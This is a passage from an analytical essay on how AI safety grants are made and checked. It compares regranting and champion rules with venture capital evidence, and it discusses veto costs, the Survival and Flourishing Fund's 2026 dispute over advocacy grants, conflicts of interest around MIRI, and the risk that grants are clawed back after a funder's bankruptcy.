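This is the best available evidence that letting an individual overrule the average needn't lower quality. But either the directors knew something that the scores didn't reflect, or the scores predicted so little that almost any reasonable selection would have done equally well. The second explanation is plausible because earlier research that Goldstein and Kearney cite found that reviewers' scores for US medical grants predicted results only among the very top proposals. The data include no results for projects that ARPA-E refused, so the study can't show which explanation is right. It also ended too early to detect a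 project that transformed its industry ten years later, which is the kind of success the agency exists to find.

A regrantor is in a weaker position than these directors, who were technical experts hired for three-year terms. The directors read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies before choosing projects, and then managed the projects they chose. Manifund asks its regrantors for about five hours a month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more like ARPA-E, because an enthusiast there can fund a project that colleagues dislike but usually hears their objections first.

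People with this kind of freedom also often don't use it. According to the Good Science Project, a newsletter about research funding, the US National Science Foundation once let its staff make small exploratory grants without the usual peer review. An evaluation based on citations, a survey and expert interviews found the grants highly successful at producing transformative results. Yet staff spent only about 0.6% of the agency's budget on these grants, though they were allowed to spend 5%. Many of the FTX Future Fund's regrantors were also slow to spend.

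### One champion on an investment committee

Venture capital firms face the same choice. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, found that at many major firms, one partner championing an early-stage deal is enough for the firm to invest. The firms said they did this to catch outliers. An earlier version of the paper, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), adds that the same firms switch to majority voting, or sometimes unanimity, for later and larger deals.

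This shows what experienced investors do when their own firms' reputations are at stake, but not that it works. Malenko and colleagues support the champion rule with a model in which the best projects are brilliant in some respects and flawed in others, and each partner sees different aspects of a project. The rule does best in the model if a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest. Regranting followed by a foundation grant looks much like the firms' two stages, with one enthusiast for the first $25,000 and a more demanding process for the next $2 million. By the same logic, regrantors should usually leave it to other funders to make large grants to established organisations, though Chen thinks such grants are sometimes right.

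*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray, 2025) uses three years of internal records from a large US startup accelerator, covering more than 7,000 applicants and 18,500 scores from individual judges. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which startups the firm would have chosen under different rules and compared how those startups did. Rules that relied on consensus led to better startups on average. A champion rule gave much more variable results, though it may have been better at finding the extreme successes. If the firm had used the most cautious rule, screening applicants by their lowest score, almost half of the startups it eventually chose might never have got an interview.

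When the same judges read applications alone, they gave scores 8% to 11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. The bias was strongest for startups with no revenue and for first-time founders, where there was little hard information. It disappeared once the judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. Scores from judges who had something in common with a founder were also worse predictors of how the startup would do.

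That is a concern for regranting, since there is little hard information about a researcher with an untested idea, and a regrantor usually decides alone. However, Fitzgerald and Ray measured the tie between people who had attended the same university, which is much weaker than having supervised someone for a year, so their result doesn't show that Evan Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland was bias. It does suggest that a regrantor should talk to somebody else before funding a person she merely feels comfortable with.

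The accelerator could settle its arguments because startups eventually succeed or fail in the market. AI safety has no equivalent test, which is why Manifund had to borrow one. A bad safety project can also do harm far beyond its budget, whereas investors can't lose more than they put in. So the case for a champion carries over best to small grants for work that is unlikely to be dangerous, and only if results in AI safety are as lopsided as among startups, which nobody has measured.

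### What a fair test would need

A reviewer would first need to list every grant from a set period, including the embarrassing ones, and decide in advance when to judge them, for example three years after payment. Without a fixed date, a funder can wait until a favourite project succeeds and then write the review. One reader of the video game post suggested that funders also label grants that are unlikely to succeed when they make them, so that nobody can later excuse a failure as a deliberate risk or claim that a safe grant was risky.

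The outcomes of rejected applicants are just as important. If 40% of a fund's grantees succeed, that is impressive when only 10% of similar rejected applicants do, but it wouldn't suggest that the grants helped if the rejected applicants succeeded at the same rate. The Long-Term Future Fund's records contain something close to a natural experiment. The fund raised its threshold from 2.5 to 2.9 between early 2023 and August, mainly for lack of money, so it began rejecting applicants with an average score of 2.7, whom it would previously have funded. Comparing applicants with that score before and after the change would show how much difference the grants made, including how many of the rejected applicants found another funder. The comparison would be imperfect because the field also changed during those months, but it would be far more informative than a list of successes.

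Scorers shouldn't know which applicants got grants or from whom. They should see what each applicant produced but not its later funding, which partly reflects what other grantmakers thought. In a small field, they will still recognise some applicants, such as Timaeus. Outside academics could score the technical work, and two people could score each project separately to show how much the scores depend on the scorer. The scale should have no upper limit, so that a project worth a hundred ordinary ones can score a hundred times as high, and it should allow negative scores for harm. Scorers would also need to ask applicants for unpublished work, given how much Sempere missed at first.

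The number of projects limits which differences in success rate can be detected. Distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 25% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 projects in each group. If success is rare, distinguishing a rate of 1 in 20 from 1 in 100 takes about 280 in each group. Manifund's 201 projects are too few for the second comparison. The Long-Term Future Fund nearly has enough, with 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023, and those applicants have had more than three and a half years to produce something.

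The reader who proposed labelling long shots in advance also suggested spending 2% of grant money on an outside evaluator. For a fund that gives $1 million a year, that would be a modest $60,000 for three years of grants. Getting access to the rejected applications is likely to be harder, because EA Funds holds them and the applicants never agreed to have a stranger grade their careers. An evaluator could ask for their consent and publish only the totals, as Sempere did for most of his grades.

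## Who can stop a bad grant, and at what cost

Regrantors, Speculators and S-process evaluators can each approve a grant alone, but someone else sends the money. The sender has legal duties and a reputation to protect, and can refuse. The schemes differ in how often the sender refuses and in whether the applicant can still get the money another way.

| Scheme | Who can stop a payment | What other evaluators or funders can do |
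|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The funder, or the company that runs the fund | Object in meetings, or publicly disendorse the grant |
| Manifund | Manifund, for any reason | Comment on the public proposal |
| Long-Term Future Fund, until 2026 | The host charity | Give the application a low score |
| Lightcone Commons | The funder whose money it is | Argue against the grant and keep their own money out of it |

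At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an evaluator's objection doesn't stop a grant. In 2025, at least two evaluators publicly disendorsed the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but it still came to $667,000. The Synthetic Mean, which is the average of all the evaluators' curves, accounted for $108,000 of that. A $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology also stood despite a disendorsement. The funder makes the final decision and can also pay for projects that the process didn't endorse.

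Manifund reviews every regrant but expects to defer to the regrantor. Its review didn't stop Dan Hendrycks's grant to his own centre's publication. This kind of review is better at catching ineligible grants than questionable ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's host had a less visible influence. EA Funds explained that the host's caution led Caleb Parikh to rule out some grants himself. Nobody can count these refusals, because the applications never reached the veto stage.

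Lightcone Commons gives funders and evaluators no way to block one another. Its nonprofit and its company can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then send the money from their own bank account or donor-advised fund. On its website, Lightcone Commons complains that many funders police their grantees' associations and reputations for good publicity. Having no veto also protects the other participants, because if anyone could block a grant, outsiders could reasonably blame everyone who let it through.

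Checking before payment sometimes prevents a grant the funder would regret. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and makes grants, was considering a proposal from a foundation connected with the Swedish newspaper *Nya Dagbladet*. Further checks that autumn showed that the paper had endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right idea about keeping ethnic groups separate, and the institute rejected the proposal in November. It still had to explain itself in public, but it hadn't paid anything, whereas an early grant from a Speculator would already have been paid.

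### The price of a wrong refusal

Suppose a funder is about to make 100 grants. One would do serious harm, and each of the other 99 would do $50,000 more good than it costs. A reviewer stops the harmful grant 80% of the time but also wrongly stops 10% of the good ones, which loses $495,000 on average. The review is worth having only if the harmful grant would do more than about $620,000 of damage.

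Review is much easier to justify when it covers fewer grants. If the reviewer checks only the 30 riskiest grants, and the harmful grant is always among them, wrong refusals cost $145,000. The review then pays for itself if the harmful grant would cause more than about $180,000 in damage.

The number of people with a veto matters as well. In the unilateralist's curse, a bad project goes ahead because one person out of many approves it. Similarly, a good project can be stopped because one person out of many vetoes it. Suppose each of nine reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of good grants, and their mistakes are independent. Only 39% of good grants survive if any one reviewer can veto, compared with more than 99.9% if blocking a grant takes a majority. But requiring a majority also lets more harmful grants through. If each reviewer recognises a harmful grant 60% of the time, a majority stops 73%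 of them, while individual vetoes would stop nearly all.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund consulted nine outside organisations in 2026, during a dispute over who could refuse which grants. Much of the dispute was about advocacy projects, which try to win over the public or lawmakers. The fund adopted new eligibility policies meant to avoid funding a large fraction of these projects. According to Oliver Habryka, it also blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations that had been led to expect money.

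Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund, also asked a new panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains why. The company takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to make and claims the right to decline any of them, most likely when the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. Where people disagreed about that balance, it wanted advice from organisations working in the same area. Each organisation on the panel could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, and add comments.

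At first the company gave Speculators and evaluators the impression that the panel would vote on grants and could approve or veto them. It now calls this a miscommunication caused by confusion among its staff. The panel's opinions aren't binding, and it has no formal role in the S-process.

Evaluators had begun to complain in public by July. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the eligibility policies wasted evaluation time and caused chaos for various groups of people, and that the fund might miss good grants because of them. Another evaluator from the round endorsed his essay but left out their greatest concern, because the fund had suggested waiting until it settled a policy in September. In its detailed reply to the essay, the company discussed software bugs and the length of the form but didn't mention advocacy.

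On 9 September the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also said in the update, which Manifund quotes, that the company had not facilitated some of the grants evaluators recommended. The company said it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

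The fund announced its recommendations on 30 September and publicly withdrew one of them on 3 October. It was for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher for whom the fund had recommended $258,000 the year before. The fund said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Its funders would not pay the rest of the recommendation, but he had already received a speculation grant. Manifund's account doesn't identify the statements, so readers can't judge from it whether the response was proportionate.

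### Was the operator right to step in?

The company has a reasonable case for some power to refuse grants, because its name is attached to every one and it couldn't be expected to help pay people who advocate violence. It also asked for advice on only about a sixth as many proposals as the roughly 200 in the main round, which takes less work than asking about every proposal.

The evaluators' objection is strongest on timing and clarity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes other limits in advance, so applicants can check them before filling in a long form. For example, it can't recommend money to charities in countries considered adversaries of the United States, and by default its grantees must release their work as open source. But some organisations ran into the advocacy limits after they had been led to expect money, and evaluators spent scarce hours on proposals that the company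 then declined. Habryka put the delayed money in the millions, but he runs a competing platform, and nobody has published the number of refused grants or their value.

The standard is also vague. An evaluator can usually tell whether somebody advocates violence, but it is much harder to predict whether a campaign will coarsen public debate, since an effective campaign against an AI company will probably make somebody angry.

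The panel's members know the field, which makes their advice useful, but they may also compete with the applicants for money and attention. The company invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. Three of the four named members received recommendations in 2025: FAR AI for $919,000, the Foundation for American Innovation for $777,000 and the Center for AI Safety for $289,000. The fourth is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the other five members chose not to be named.

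Speculators and evaluators typically see only the number of positive and negative opinions. An evaluator who sees five negative opinions can't tell whether they came from disinterested experts or from rivals. The company withholds individual answers so that members can speak freely, though its staff and the funders see them. Sharing the comments without names would at least let evaluators judge the reasons.

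These refusals don't bind the funders, who can still make grants outside the process. If Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz disagreed with the company about an advocacy group, either could pay the group directly. The group would still have lost months, and it might never learn that it needed to ask for direct funding.

Wentworth's case is different because the people who withdrew the money owned it, and no scheme described here can force a donor to give. A scheme can still discourage late changes of mind, as Lightcone Commons does by banning funders who lock in their grants and then fail to pay. A researcher could hire someone on the strength of a recommendation more confidently there than at the older fund, where only the early grant was safe. The platform's final checks could still stop the payment, though.

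The company expects to use its power more if AI causes growing disorder, because it thinks more AI-related grants would then carry serious risks. If so, the advocacy dispute could return in later rounds unless applicants learn the limits before they apply.

### Judging friends and employers

The people who know an applicant best are often friends, former colleagues or mentors, so a strict rule against conflicts of interest would remove much of the knowledge that makes regrantors useful. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, therefore proposed that relatively few conflicts should prevent a grant or exclude a manager completely from the decision, but that managers should err on the side of disclosing every relevant tie. It would exclude a manager who was in a romantic or sexual relationship with an applicant, or whose relationship with them had ended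 less than a year before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had a firmer rule in its 2021 round. Evaluators declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the group voted on them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't fund it or otherwise join the discussion.

Recusal changes less in the S-process than it would on a committee, because one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get an organisation funded. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has an independent 20% chance of wanting to fund an organisation. The chance that at least one of them does is 93%, and it is still 89% if two of them work there and step aside. An evaluator who steps aside can also still influence her employer's competitors' funding, because she continues to judge their applications.

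The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most visible case. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both from MIRI, were two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three Freedom Track evaluators recommended $1,561,000.

One would expect these figures if Bourgon and Soares recused themselves and an evaluator on the other track thought highly of MIRI. One would also expect them if the two had persuaded the Freedom Track's evaluators in conversation, or if those evaluators had wanted to please colleagues. The Main Track's figure could also be low because the Freedom Track had already met MIRI's needs. So the split is not evidence of favouritism or proof that recusal kept the decision independent. It does show that an organisation can receive one of the round's largest recommendations while two of its people are on the panel.

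People outside the fund also had a say, because all but $215,000 of the total was a matching pledge. That $215,000 equaled MIRI's earlier speculation grant. The results don't name the Speculators who approved that grant, so readers can't check whether they had ties to MIRI.

It would help if evaluators published more of their own inputs, which the fund allows if they protect applicants' privacy and their colleagues' anonymity. For example, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, the two named Freedom evaluators, could publish their curves for MIRI. Readers would then know roughly how much support came from each of them and how much from the third evaluator, who is anonymous. Nobody outside the fund can check an anonymous evaluator for conflicts of interest.

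### When the donor goes bankrupt

Reviews, vetoes and recusals all protect the funder from a bad grantee. Grantees also need protection in case the funder is bad, as FTX's grantees learned when it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

US bankruptcy law lets the people who take over a failed company try to recover gifts it made while insolvent in the two years before its bankruptcy. The FTX Future Fund launched in February of the year FTX failed, so all of its grants fell within that period, including those its regrantors had chosen. FTX's new managers asked recipients of the company's donations to return the money and warned that they would go to court to recover it. They added that giving an equal sum to charity would not protect anyone from a claim. Effective Ventures, which then hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, later agreed to pay back about $27 million.

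If the researcher had received $50,000 from an FTX regrantor in March 2022 and spent it on rent and computing by November, she could have faced a demand to return money she no longer had, however good her work was. Grantees with money left had to decide whether it was safe to spend, so a good project could stall even if every judgement about it had been correct. Regrantors had little chance of preventing this, because their budgets also came from FTX.

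Having several funders spreads this risk without reducing the expected loss. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of going bankrupt and having its grants reclaimed. With one funder, the researcher has a 5% chance of having to repay all $50,000. With three equal funders whose bankruptcies are independent, she has a 14% chance of at least one demand, but each is for about $16,700, and she will almost never face all three. The expected loss is $2,500 either way, though most people would find the smaller demand much easier to manage.

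AI safety funders' fortunes are probably linked, since an AI crash could hit several of them at once. One commenter on Chen's questions about this thought a crash might be tolerable, because safety funding could matter much less if AI had stalled. A crash would also harm existing grantees less than FTX's collapse did. A donor whose shares fall by 80% will probably make fewer new grants, but nobody can demand the old ones back unless the donor becomes insolvent.
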